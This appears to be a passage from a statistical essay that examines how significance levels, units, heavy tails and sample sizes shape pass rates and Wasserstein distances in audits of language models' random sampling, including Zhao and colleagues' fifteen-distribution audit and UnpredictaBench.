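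Such disagreements also occurred between models at the usual temperature. When the target was a chi-square distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, Llama-4-Scout's batch passed the KS test with a W1 of 0.66, while GPT-OSS's failed with 0.59.

Neither measure detects missing extreme values well. The model that output 190 cm for everyone taller than that has a W1 of only 0.06 cm, well below the noise floor of 0.41 cm, because few heights change, and each by only a few centimetres. By contrast, ten heights of 250 cm among 1,000 perfect draws would raise W1 to roughly 0.8 cm or more.

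### Targets with no finite distance

The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Panaretos and Zemel state that W1 needs both distributions to have a finite mean, as do Zhao and colleagues where they give the formula. Beyond the largest output, the gap between the empirical CDF and the Cauchy CDF shrinks only like 1/(πx). The area between the two CDFs is therefore infinite, and so is the W1 distance from any finite set of outputs to a Cauchy target.

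Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report Cauchy distances of 2.7 to 8.3. These values are finite because they are computed from a finite sample of 1,000 reference draws, but they don't estimate any fixed quantity and depend heavily on the few most extreme draws. A model that always answered 0 would have a W1 equal to the average absolute value of the reference draws, which is typically about 5 but sometimes more than 10. The W1 between two sets of 1,000 draws from the Cauchy distribution itself is typically 2 or 3. GPT-4o's batch, which passed the KS test on this target, had a W1 of 3.3.

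For some targets, W1 is finite but the noise floor shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The formula for the floor works only if the integral of √(F(1 − F)) is finite, which requires slightly more than a finite variance. Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom meets this condition, but its tails are heavy enough that the formula gives 0.15 for two samples of 1,000, compared with the more accurate 0.12 in the table.

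### Averages across targets

To compare models, Zhao and colleagues averaged W1 within three groups of target distributions, from basic to complex. The Cauchy distribution is one of eight in the hardest group, and in batch generation it accounts for more than half of the group's total W1 for at least six of the eleven models. The table gives the group's average W1 for four models with and without the Cauchy distribution.

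| Model | All eight targets | Without Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.23 | 0.56 |

With the Cauchy target, GPT-4o is clearly ahead of the other three. Without it, all four are close together and Gemini is slightly ahead.

The remaining targets have a milder form of the same problem, because W1 has the units of the outputs. Expressing GPT-4o's heights in millimetres would raise their W1 from 6.3 to 63. The standard deviation of a uniform target between 0 and 1 is 0.29, while that of a chi-square target with 5 degrees of freedom is 3.16, so errors of the same relative size give a W1 about eleven times as large for the second. Zhao and colleagues interpret the rise in average W1 from the easiest group to the hardest as a loss of fidelity. Part of that rise would occur even with a perfect sampler, whose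 average would go from about 0.03 to several tenths. Their pass rates, which do not depend on units, are better evidence that the models did worse on the complex targets.

### Making distances comparable

The simplest correction is to divide W1 by the target's standard deviation. In batch generation, Qwen3's uniform numbers had a W1 of 0.10, or 0.35 standard deviations, and GPT-4o's chi-square draws had a W1 of 0.93, or 0.29 standard deviations. Qwen3's error was therefore larger relative to the target's spread. GPT-4o's heights were 0.63 standard deviations from their target. Dividing by the noise floor would also remove the units, but the result would grow with the sample size for any model that misses the target.

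Dividing doesn't solve the problem of outliers or infinite distances. To handle those, the auditor can replace each output x with F(x), as in the one-sample KS test, and measure W1 on the probability scale. For any continuous target, W1 is then the distance from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. It can't exceed 0.5, and the noise floor for 1,000 outputs is always 0.010. One table of critical values is again enough, and the cut-off for 1,000 outputs at α = 0.01 is about 0.024. If the auditor has only reference draws, they can use the method of Ramdas and colleagues, which replaces each output with the share of draws at or below it and gives a test whose critical values don't depend on the target.

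On this scale, GPT-4o's heights are about 0.19 from the target if they are treated as normal. The stray value of 1,900 adds at most 0.001, and a Cauchy target causes no difficulty. However, the distance is no longer in centimetres and no longer gives an upper limit on the error in the average.

Trimming keeps the distance in the same units as the outputs. The auditor compares only the middle of the two distributions, for example from the 1st to the 99th percentile, so a few extreme outputs have little effect and even a Cauchy target has a finite distance. Panaretos and Zemel mention trimmed versions of a related distance that statisticians have used since the 1990s. The auditor should decide in advance what share to trim and list the most extreme outputs separately, since trimming can hide faults that only untrimmed W1 would have revealed.

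When targets differ in kind as much as the fifteen in this audit, reporting each distance separately, next to its noise floor, is safer than averaging them. Readers can then see that GPT-4o's batch came close to a perfect sampler on Student's t, but that its distance from the Laplace target was more than three times the noise floor.

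## An audit of fifteen distributions: how the significance level sets the pass rate

A pass rate depends on the significance level α but, unlike an average W1, not on the units of the outputs. Zhao and colleagues calculated the pass rates of their fifteen-distribution audit at three levels, so their results show how much the choice of α affects the pass rate.

The audit covered eleven models: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Gemini-3-pro and Gemma-3-27B from Google, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2. Each model generated 1,000 numbers for each of the 15 targets in a single batch, and another 1,000 through independent requests, giving 165 tests for each sampling method. The researchers used a chi-square test for the three discrete targets and a two-sample KS test with 1,000 reference draws for the twelve continuous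 ones. A model passed a test if the p-value was above 0.01.

In batch generation, GPT-4o passed the most tests, six of 15 (40%). The median model passed one (7%), and Qwen3, Mistral and Llama-3.3 passed none. With independent requests, ten of the eleven models failed every test. The other, Llama-4, passed one, on the Bernoulli target, which is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

The table lists the targets in each of Zhao and colleagues' three groups. The number after each target is how many of the eleven models produced a passing batch.

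| Group | Targets | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Uniform 6, Bernoulli 3, normal 2 | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| Bounded or discrete | Beta 1, binomial 0, Poisson 0, exponential 0 | 1 of 44 (2%) |
| Complex | Student's t 2, Laplace 2, Cauchy 1, chi-square 1, F 0, gamma 0, Weibull 0, logistic 0 | 6 of 88 (7%) |

They conclude that models sample less faithfully as the targets get more complex. Pass rates fall steeply after the basic group, but they are lowest in the middle group. GPT-4o passed all three basic targets, none of the middle four and three of the complex eight. Part of this may come from the tests, because two of the middle targets are discrete and are checked with the chi-square test, which has no added noise from reference draws.

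The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. Zhao and colleagues write that no model passed the Cauchy or chi-square targets. This is true of independent requests, but their table marks a pass for GPT-4o's batch on the Cauchy target and for Llama-4's on the chi-square target. The pass rates agree with the table, since Llama-4's 7% in batch generation consists of that one pass. In an earlier version, Zhao and colleagues gave the median batch pass rate as 13%, although the rates in its tables were the same and their median is 7%. (The median is 13% if one leaves out the three models that passed nothing.)

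### Later models

Guo and colleagues tested five newer models with independent requests: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax-M2.5 and two sizes of Qwen3.5. They used five continuous targets, made 200 requests for each, and repeated every experiment five times. When they simply asked for a number, the average D ranged from 0.185 to 0.717 across the 25 combinations of model and target. Every average was well above the one-sample KS cut-offs for 200 outputs, which are 0.096 at α = 0.05 and 0.115 at α = 0.01.

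Claude Opus 4.6 had the worst result, on the uniform target between 0 and 1, with a D of 0.717 and a W1 of 0.300. A model that always answered 0.72, or always answered 0.28, would have a D of 0.72 and a W1 of 0.30, so Claude probably gave nearly the same number in every call.

### A smaller α makes passing easier

A model passes more easily at α = 0.01 than at α = 0.05. Any outputs that pass at 0.05 also pass at 0.01, because a p-value above 0.05 is also above 0.01. People often call 0.01 stricter, as Zhao and colleagues do, but it is stricter only about the evidence needed to reject a model.

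The table shows what this means for 1,000 outputs. The KS cut-offs come from the formula in the section on heights, with 1,000 reference draws. The last column is for the chi-square test on the Bernoulli target, where about 700 of the outputs should be ones.

| α | KS cut-off | Number of ones that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.061 | 672 to 728 |
| 0.01 | 0.073 | 663 to 737 |
| 0.005 | 0.077 | 660 to 740 |

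The model in the earlier example, which makes everyone 1.5 cm too tall, has a largest gap of 0.06. It would pass the KS test about a quarter of the time at α = 0.05, about half the time at 0.01 and slightly more often at 0.005. If the model made everyone 3 cm too tall, the largest gap would be 0.12 and it would almost always fail at all three levels.

The models in the audit show the same pattern. These are the numbers of batches that passed, out of 15 for each model.

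| Model | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 (33%) | 6 (40%) | 6 (40%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 2 (13%) | 3 (20%) | 5 (33%) |
| Gemini-3-pro | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 (7%) | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 (7%) | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 (7%) | 1 (7%) | 1 (7%) |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0 | 1 (7%) | 1 (7%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 (7%) | 1 (7%) |
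| Qwen3, Mistral, Llama-3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eleven models | 12 of 165 | 18 of 165 | 20 of 165 |

With independent requests, nothing changed. Llama-4 passed its one test at all three levels, and the other ten models passed none.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the threshold. This holds for the main finding, since at least 145 of the 165 batches failed at every level and the median pass rate stayed at 7%. The results for individual models depend more on the threshold. Kimi-K2 passed two and a half times as many tests at α = 0.005 as at 0.05, and its gap behind GPT-4o shrank from three tests at 0.05 to one at 0.005.

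### Why only borderline results change

Changing α from 0.05 to 0.005 affects a result only if its p-value lies between those two values. For the KS test with 1,000 outputs and 1,000 reference draws, this corresponds to a statistic D between about 0.061 and 0.077. The range is narrow because the p-value, roughly 2·exp(−1,000·D²), falls very quickly as D grows. Doubling D from 0.073 to 0.146 lowers the p-value from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁹.

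Most results from the independent requests were far beyond this range. On the uniform target, the lowest W1 of any model was 0.15. D is at least as large as W1 on a range of length 1, so D was also at least about 0.15 for every model. The p-values were therefore below 10⁻⁸, and every model would have failed at any conventional α. Jang and colleagues found a similarly clear failure when they asked a model 200 times to flip a coin. It answered heads 85% of the time, which gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²³.

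Six of the 18 batches that passed at α = 0.01 had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. A perfect sampler's p-value falls in that range only 4% of the time, so 18 passes from perfect samplers would include fewer than one such p-value on average. Several of the six batches probably had real faults that the test narrowly failed to detect. The six include Llama-4's pass on the chi-square target and Gemma's on the uniform target.

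In Guo and colleagues' results, the significance level changed the number of passes only with a method that brought models closer to the cut-off. Each model wrote two random strings and compared them character by character, with each comparison giving a 1 or a 0. It then turned the resulting 16 digits into a number between 0 and 1, and that number into a draw from the target. With this method, the average D was below the α = 0.05 cut-off in 12 of the 25 combinations and below the α = 0.01 cut-off in 15. With direct prompting, no combination had an average D below either cut-off.

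An average D below the cut-off does not prove that a model samples well. With 200 outputs, a perfect sampler's D averages about 0.06. The larger Qwen3.5 model's averages on all five targets were between 0.069 and 0.083, which is below the α = 0.05 cut-off but higher than a perfect sampler's average.

### What a perfect sampler would score

A perfect sampler fails each test with probability α, so it will sometimes score below 100%. At α = 0.01, it passes 99% of tests on average and has a 0.99¹⁵ = 86% chance of passing all 15. At α = 0.05, it passes 95% on average, and its chance of passing all 15 falls to 0.95¹⁵ = 46%. At α = 0.005, the chance of passing all 15 is 93%. These figures assume independent draws and accurate p-values, and very small expected counts in the Poisson test would lower them a little.

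If all eleven models had been perfect samplers, about 163 of the 165 tests would have passed at α = 0.01. The models passed 18 in batch generation and 1 with independent requests.

The same calculation helps to interpret a high score. If a future model passed 13 of the 15 tests at α = 0.01, this would be a bad sign, because a perfect sampler scores 13 or lower only about 1% of the time. At α = 0.05 the same score would be unremarkable, because a perfect sampler scores 13 or lower about 17% of the time.

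An auditor can push a perfect sampler's score close to 100% by making α very small. Abaskohi and colleagues set α to 0.0001 and checked that samples from the true distributions then scored 100%. But a smaller α also lets more faulty models pass.

### Corrections for multiple tests also raise pass rates

With 15 tests at α = 0.05, a perfect sampler has a 54% chance of failing at least one. The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. Each test then uses α = 0.05/15 = 0.0033, and the chance of any false rejection is at most 5%.

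Correcting for multiple tests makes an audit easier to pass, because the model passes when the test does not reject it. In most research, the correction makes success harder, because researchers hope for a rejection, such as evidence that a drug works. Correcting for 15 tests raises the KS cut-off from 0.061 to 0.080, and correcting for all 165 batches would raise it to 0.094.

The pass rate also depends on the choice of correction. Kimi-K2 passed five tests at α = 0.005, so it would pass at least five with the Bonferroni correction for 15 tests. Holm's method gives the same 5% guarantee, but it compares the smallest p-value with α/15, the next with α/14, and so on, and stops rejecting at the first p-value above its threshold. Most of Kimi's batches failed by a wide margin, so Holm's method would compare the borderline p-values with thresholds of at least 0.05/5 = 0.01, which would leave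 Kimi with two or three passes.

A correction for multiple testing makes sense if the auditor wants to know whether a model fails on any target. For a pass rate, it is simpler to leave α uncorrected and compare the observed rate with the 95% or 99% that a perfect sampler would average.

### One test is worth seven percentage points

With 15 tests, each result changes the pass rate by 6.7 percentage points, so GPT-5.2's 13% and DeepSeek's 7% differ by a single test. One result changes the group pass rate by 33 points in the basic group and 25 in the middle one, so GPT-4o's 100% on basic targets means it passed three tests.

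Even GPT-4o's lead over Kimi-K2, with a pass rate of 40% against 20%, is weak evidence that it samples better in general. Both models passed on the Bernoulli target and Student's t. Their results differed on five other targets, where GPT-4o passed on four and Kimi-K2 on one. Five tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

Another batch from the same model might also give a different result. The conference that published the paper asks researchers whether their figures come from a single run. In *Responsible NLP Checklist*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) replied that they computed pass rates and distances over 1,000 samples per condition, and did not mention repeated runs. Those samples show the variation within a batch but not between batches.

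The paper's other experiments suggest that this difference can be large. Zhao and colleagues varied top-p, a setting that restricts a model to its most likely next words or digits. On the uniform target, Gemma's batch passed at a top-p of 0.9, failed at 0.95 and passed again at 1.0. Gradually raising top-p is unlikely to cause such a reversal, so chance differences between batches more plausibly explain it.

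Temperature had a larger effect than α. These are the numbers of batches that passed at α = 0.01.

| Temperature | GPT-4o | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4o's passes fell from six to zero when the temperature dropped from 1.0 to 0.5, but fell by only one when α rose from 0.01 to 0.05. At a temperature of 1.2 the two models had the same number of passes, although three of GPT-4o's batches were unreadable and could not pass. Where resources allow, an auditor should therefore generate several batches for each target and report the temperature and how many batches passed.

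### Does α = 0.01 keep minor deviations from counting as failures?

Zhao and colleagues chose α = 0.01 because a test on 1,000 samples can detect small differences, and they did not want to treat "minor deviations as substantive failures". They followed Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), who gave the same reason in *Do LLMs Play Dice?* for using α = 0.01 with only 100 samples.

Changing α from 0.05 to 0.01 does little to address this reasonable concern. With 1,000 outputs and 1,000 reference draws, the KS cut-off rises only from 0.061 to 0.073. For the heights, this raises the error in the mean needed to reach the cut-off from 1.5 cm to 1.8 cm. In the audit, six of 165 batches failed at 0.05 but passed at 0.01.

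Sample size affects the cut-off much more than the significance level does. With 100 outputs and 100 reference draws, the cut-off at α = 0.01 is 0.23, more than three times as high as with 1,000 of each. This may help explain why some much older models did fairly well in the 2024 study. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, passed half of its tests on a normal target, while nine of the eleven models in the 2026 audit failed theirs. The prompts also differed, so the results are not directly comparable.

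The auditor also cannot hold the tolerance steady by adjusting α. Keeping the cut-off at 0.073 would require an α of about 2 × 10⁻²³ with 10,000 outputs and 10,000 reference draws, and would reject about 90% of perfect samplers with 100 of each.

It is better to decide directly how large a deviation is acceptable. An auditor might accept a gap of up to 0.10 between the model's true CDF and the target's. With 1,000 independent outputs, there is at least a 99% chance that the empirical CDF is within 0.051 of the model's true CDF everywhere. If the auditor computes D from the target's formula instead of reference draws, a D above 0.151 therefore shows that the model is outside the tolerance, a D below 0.049 shows that it is within it, and a D in between is inconclusive.

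With 10,000 outputs, the margin shrinks from 0.051 to 0.016, and only values between 0.084 and 0.116 remain undecided. A model with a true gap of 0.05 would almost certainly be accepted, but an ordinary KS test at α = 0.01 on the same outputs would almost certainly reject it.

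## UnpredictaBench: how the number of samples sets the pass rate

UnpredictaBench, by Abaskohi and colleagues, reports every model's score at seven sample sizes from 1 to 100, which shows how the pass rate depends on the number of samples. It has 448 tasks, built mostly from 40 distributions. Some tasks name the target, such as a Poisson distribution with mean 18. Others describe a process and leave the model to work out the distribution, for example the number of failures among six components with different failure rates, or the output of a short program. Thirty tasks concern unpredictable computer behaviour, such as which of two network packets arrives first. In another twenty, the model has to shuffle a list, but the score depends only on which element it puts first.

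Each model answers each task in 100 separate calls, at a temperature of 1.0 and with reasoning off. A two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the answers with 10,000 reference draws, and the model passes the task if the p-value is at least 0.0001. KS@N is the percentage of tasks that a model passes when the test uses N of its outputs. Because this threshold is so low, a perfect sampler has about a 96% chance of passing all 448 tasks.

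The table gives KS@N for five of the twenty models. The second column shows the largest gap between the two empirical CDFs that still passes when the target is continuous.

| N | Largest passing gap | Nemotron-3 Super | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 94.9% | 97.1% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 98.4% | 94.9% | 65.8% |
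| 10 | 0.65 | 88.6% | 89.0% | 88.1% | 76.7% | 39.8% |
| 20 | 0.48 | 77.2% | 74.2% | 63.0% | 33.8% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 0.31 | 51.9% | 42.5% | 30.8% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 32.6% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 4.7% | 8.1% |

Nemotron-3 Super, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, had the highest score at N = 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Nemotron at N = 2, but its score at N = 100 was a seventh of Nemotron's.

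### What it takes to pass at each sample size

At N = 1, every model scores 100% because the test cannot reject a single output, even an answer of one million when the model was asked for a number between 0 and 1. One output can fall in 10,001 places among 10,000 reference draws, and the most extreme places are below or above all of them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/10,001, or about 0.0002, which still passes. The score therefore does not support Abaskohi and colleagues' statement that it confirms each model can produce at least one plausible value.

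At N = 2, a model fails only if both outputs lie in the same 0.7% tail of the target distribution, or beyond it. A model that gives sensible answers rarely fails, even if it gives the same answer every time.

If the target is continuous and a model always answers with the same number, it passes with five outputs when that number lies between the 14th and 86th percentiles of the target. With ten outputs, the number has to lie between about the 35th and 65th percentiles. With 18, it must be almost exactly the median, and with 19 or more the model always fails. Qwen3.5-35B, which tends to repeat a single number, scored 79.6% at N = 5, 49.2% at N = 10 and 11.9% at N = 20.

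Small samples therefore mostly reveal absurd answers, while larger ones also reveal repetition. This probably explains why Claude scores well above Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, up to N = 20 but below it from N = 50. Llama's score even rises between N = 2 and N = 5, which can happen when three sensible outputs outweigh two absurd ones.

Repetition can go undetected on a discrete target even at N = 100. If the correct answer is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, a model that always answers 1 has a gap of only 0.10 and passes. This may partly explain why targets with two outcomes were the easiest, with an average pass rate of 43.0% across models at N = 100. The average was 13.5% for uniform targets and 4.8% for beta targets, although both were around 90% at N = 10.

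### Why two pass rates can't be compared

Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 in their audit of 15 target distributions. With independent requests at the same temperature, neither model passed on any of the targets. On UnpredictaBench, they passed 23.9% and 21.7% of the tasks. The two audits use different tasks and prompts, but they also differ in how large an error they allow.

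For UnpredictaBench, α = 0.0001 gives c = 2.225, so the usual formula puts the cut-off at 2.225 × √((100 + 10,000)/(100 × 10,000)), or 0.224. The exact cut-off is slightly lower, about 0.22. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, with 1,000 outputs, 1,000 reference draws and α = 0.01, the cut-off is 0.073.

For heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, making everyone 5.6 cm too tall gives a gap of 0.22, while making everyone 1.8 cm too tall gives a gap of 0.073. A model with the right mean but only half the intended standard deviation has a gap of 0.16. It would usually pass UnpredictaBench's rule and almost always fail the other.

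Nearly all of this difference comes from the number of outputs. If UnpredictaBench used 1,000 outputs per task and changed nothing else, its cut-off would be 0.074. Its smaller α raises the cut-off about as much as its larger reference sample lowers it.

The same sampling ability could therefore produce a 24% pass rate on one benchmark and 0% on the other. The pass rates could be compared only if both audits used the same targets, cut-off and temperature. Nemotron's average score on the text and code tasks, for example, was 5.2% at a temperature of 0.1, 34.2% at 1.0 and 39.6% at 1.2.

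Abaskohi and colleagues collected 1,000 outputs per task from four small models. The best of them, Ministral-3 3B, scored 19.4% with 100 of these and 14.7% with all 1,000. (The paper's text gives this model a score of 1.35% in the main experiment, but its main table gives 15.41%, which fits the other experiments better.) The fall is small given that the cut-off shrinks to a third of its size, so on most of the tasks Ministral passed, its outputs must have been close to the target.

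In the same experiment, Ministral's score on 100 outputs rose from 16.6% to 19.4% when the researchers collected 1,000 outputs instead of 100, and the other three models improved too. The researchers suggest that more attempts make it more likely that some outputs resemble the target. But if each output comes from a separate call and the 100 are chosen without looking at their values, making more calls doesn't change how well they fit on average. The rise must therefore come from chance, a change in the models' answers, or the way the researchers chose the 100.

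### A standardised W1 that also grows with the sample

UnpredictaBench's second score compares W1 with its values in 999 random shuffles of the pooled outputs and reference draws. The score is

z = (W1 − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of W1 across the shuffles. It has no units, and a perfect sampler averages about zero.

The score still depends on the number of outputs, N. Both μ and σ shrink roughly as 1/√N, while the W1 of a model with a fixed error approaches a fixed value. W1/σ therefore grows roughly as √N, and μ/σ stays about the same.

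Suppose a model makes everyone 3 cm too tall. With 100 outputs, μ is about 1.3 cm and σ is about 0.45 cm, so z is about 4. The same 3 cm error gives a z of about 10 with 400 outputs and about 17 with 1,000.

In this respect z behaves like a p-value, so it is useful only for comparing models tested with the same number of outputs, as in UnpredictaBench. An auditor who wants to know how far off the heights are should also report W1.

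### Older results from 100 samples

Earlier work also used small samples. In *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024), Gu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Vicuna on five distributions, asking for 100 numbers in one response. Claude 2.1 passed 45% of its tests on a uniform target, and 55% when the prompt also asked it to name the distribution.

Zhao and colleagues say these findings are in tension with earlier reports of failure and criticise the sample of 100 as too small. That criticism is fair, but the results were not especially favourable overall. More than half of the 25 combinations of model and distribution had a pass rate of zero with the basic prompt, and the average was 11%. Gu and colleagues themselves concluded that the models sampled poorly.

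The 2026 audit reports the same average pass rate in batch generation. But the older models were tested with only 100 outputs, which made the test two to three times as lenient, depending on the number of reference draws.

The prompts also make the older results hard to interpret. For the normal distribution, Gu and colleagues told the model that a classmate had averaged 70 points in maths and asked for 100 possible future scores. The prompt gave no standard deviation, so a model could fail just by using a different spread from the one the researchers assumed.

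### Falling p-values from 50 to 2,000 samples

Zhao and colleagues varied the sample size for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 and tracked both p-values and W1. The targets were the standard normal distribution and the Bernoulli distribution with a 70% chance of a 1. With independent requests, both models failed the normal target at every sample size. Even at 50 outputs, the gap exceeded the test's cut-off, which is about 0.24 with 1,000 reference draws.

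In batch generation, the p-values for the normal target fell below 0.01 as the batches grew past 1,000. Zhao and colleagues treat this and the rising W1 as a sign that sampling gets worse in longer responses.

A p-value alone can't show how far a model's outputs are from the target, because it also depends on the number of samples. Suppose a model's numbers always have a gap of 0.10 from the target, and an auditor compares independent outputs with 1,000 reference draws. If the measured gap is also 0.10, the p-value is about 0.33 with 100 outputs, 0.0025 with 500 and 0.000003 with 2,000. The same model passes comfortably with 100 outputs and clearly fails with 2,000.

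The rise in W1 is better evidence of a change within batches. An auditor can check for such a change by cutting a long response into equal blocks, of 500 numbers for example, and comparing D between them. Because the blocks are the same size, a steady rise in D from block to block would suggest a change in the outputs.

### With enough data, every imperfect model fails

In 1938, the statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out that real data never follow a normal curve exactly, so a chi-square test will reject the curve if the sample is large enough. He added that there seems to be little point in testing a small sample if the researcher already knows what a large one would show.

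The KS test can also detect any fixed gap, given enough outputs. Its cut-off against a known target at α = 0.05 is about 1.36/√n, which falls to 0.10 at about 180 outputs, 0.05 at about 740 and 0.01 at about 18,000. If the error is halved, the auditor can still detect it with four times as many outputs.

With enough outputs, even a harmless difference leads to rejection. Suppose a model samples perfectly from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 but rounds to two decimal places, which few users of the numbers would care about. Rounding alone creates a gap of 0.005, so the model fails every time once there are more than about 74,000 outputs.

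An auditor can deal with this by reporting how large the difference is, reporting how many outputs it takes to detect it, or testing whether it is small enough to accept.

### Reporting the distance

Guo and colleagues chose the first option when they compared three ways of prompting a model for a random number. One was to ask for the number directly. Another was String Seed of Thought, a method by Misaki and Akiba in which the model writes a random string and then works out its own way of turning it into a sample. The third was Dual-Seed Comparison, the two-string method described earlier. Each of the 25 combinations of model and target had five repeats of 200 outputs.

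Dual-Seed Comparison had the lowest average D in 24 of the 25 combinations and the lowest W1 in 24. It reduced the error by a median of 58.5% compared with the better of the other two methods.

A pass rate would have hidden much of the difference between the other two methods. String Seed of Thought had a lower average D than direct prompting in 19 of the 25 combinations, but its average was below the α = 0.05 cut-off of 0.096 in only one of them, and direct prompting's average was never below it.

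Reporting both distances also reveals problems that one distance alone would miss. When MiniMax-M2.5 sampled from the normal distribution, String Seed of Thought lowered D from 0.185 to 0.159 but raised W1 from 0.68 to 3.0. The standard deviation of W1 across the five repeats was 3.9. A few extreme outputs in some of the repeats probably caused both the increase in W1 and its large spread.

Some of the distances are so small that 200 outputs are too few to detect any remaining error. With Dual-Seed Comparison, the smaller Qwen3.5 model had an average D of 0.053 and a W1 of 0.017 on the beta target. A perfect sampler would average about 0.06 and 0.015.

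Pooling the five repeats of 200 outputs would have given a more precise result. With 1,000 outputs, a perfect sampler's average D is only 0.027. Averaging the five separate values of D reduces random variation but doesn't remove the part of D that comes from small samples.

Pooling repeats can make a test much more sensitive, as an experiment with exam questions shows. The researchers had the same Qwen model write 200 medical questions in each of five repeats, with the correct answer spread evenly over A to D. With Dual-Seed Comparison, the average χ² was 2.9, close to the 3 that a perfect sampler would average. But at α = 0.05, a letter must be correct about 35% of the time for a test on 200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Pooled over all 1,000 questions, the letters' shares were 26.2%, 25.0%, 24.7% and 24.1%, which give a χ² of 0.9. This is much stronger evidence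 that the method works.

The sample size also affects comparisons of χ² between studies. With direct prompting, the Qwen model had an average χ² of 174 on 200 questions, while GPT-OSS had 577 on 1,000 questions in Zhao and colleagues' version of the task. Qwen's bias was larger despite its lower χ², with a Cohen's w of 0.93 compared with 0.76 for GPT-OSS.

### Reporting how many outputs it takes to reject

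An auditor can instead use Berkson's problem to measure how good a model is. In *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, Lindsay and Liu (2010) start from the view that statistical models are almost always false. They define a model credibility index as the largest sample size at which samples from the model and from the true source are nearly indistinguishable, so a higher index means a better model. They estimate the index by drawing smaller samples from the data.

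The sample size at which a test rejects half the time is one way to make "nearly indistinguishable" precise. A similar measure for UnpredictaBench is the number of outputs per task at which a model fails half of its tasks. Interpolating between the sample sizes in the table gives about 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29 for GPT-5.4, 40 for GPT-4o and 53 for Nemotron. These numbers are easier to interpret than a pass rate at N = 100. Someone who needs only ten plausible values per task could use any of the last three models for most tasks, but none of them would be suitable for a simulation that needs thousands.

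*The Adequate Bootstrap* (2016) objects that the index has different meanings for different distributions. For example, the index will often be higher if an analyst groups the data first, because grouped values carry less information than individual ones. This makes it hard to decide what counts as a good score.

The index also depends on the test. A one-sample KS test at α = 0.05 needs about 5,800 outputs to reject the earlier model that samples heights perfectly but writes 190 cm for everyone who should be taller. Checking whether any heights are above 190 cm takes only about 170 outputs, because a perfect sampler would produce at least one such height in 170 outputs 95% of the time. Auditors who report such an index should therefore name the test and the significance level.

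Another option is to fix the sample size and report how often the test rejects. *Spectral Diffusion Processes* (Phillips, Seror and colleagues, 2022) did this for models that generate whole curves, such as hourly pedestrian counts on a Melbourne street. On the pedestrian data, the test rejected the paper's own model 5.3% of the time and a Gaussian process, a standard alternative, 20.1% of the time. At α = 0.05, the test would reject a perfect model 5% of the time. The rejection rate is more informative than a single pass or fail, but it would still rise with more samples for any imperfect model.

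### Testing whether the error is small enough

An ordinary goodness-of-fit test assumes that the model fits perfectly and looks for evidence against that assumption. Wellek (2021), in *Testing for goodness rather than lack of fit of continuous probability distributions*, argues that this is backwards, because the aim is usually to establish that the fit is good enough, and a significant result can only establish that it is bad.

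An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, the largest acceptable difference from the target. The null hypothesis is that the model's true difference is at least that large, and the model passes only if its outputs give enough evidence to reject it. Axel Munk and Claudia Czado published such a test in 1998, based on a trimmed Wasserstein distance. Wellek notes that similar tests already existed for discrete distributions and extends the approach to continuous ones.

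Because of this reversal, too few outputs stop a good model from passing an equivalence test, whereas in an ordinary test they help a bad model pass. The significance level α now limits the chance of accepting a model whose error is at or beyond the tolerance, so a smaller α makes passing harder.

When gender was the only attribute, for example, 51.9% of DeepSeek's image prompts described men, against a target of 49.5%, and the model passed the chi-square test. If the auditor accepts an error of up to three percentage points, the true share of men must be between 46.5% and 52.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.8% to 55.0%, so the true share could easily be above 52.5%, and the model does not pass with this tolerance. At α = 0.05, even a model that matched the target exactly would need about 2,400 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing.

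### A tolerance for the gap between two CDFs

For a continuous target, the auditor can use the rule given earlier for a tolerance of 0.10, and accept the model if D is below the tolerance by more than a margin for sampling error. The margin comes from a confidence band around the empirical CDF. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that large errors in the empirical CDF are exponentially unlikely, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. For n independent outputs, the probability that the empirical CDF is more than ε away from the model's true CDF at any point is at most

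2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2n)), or about 1.36/√n. With 10,000 outputs, ε is about 0.0136, so the auditor can be at least 95% confident that the model's true CDF lies within that distance of the empirical CDF at every point.

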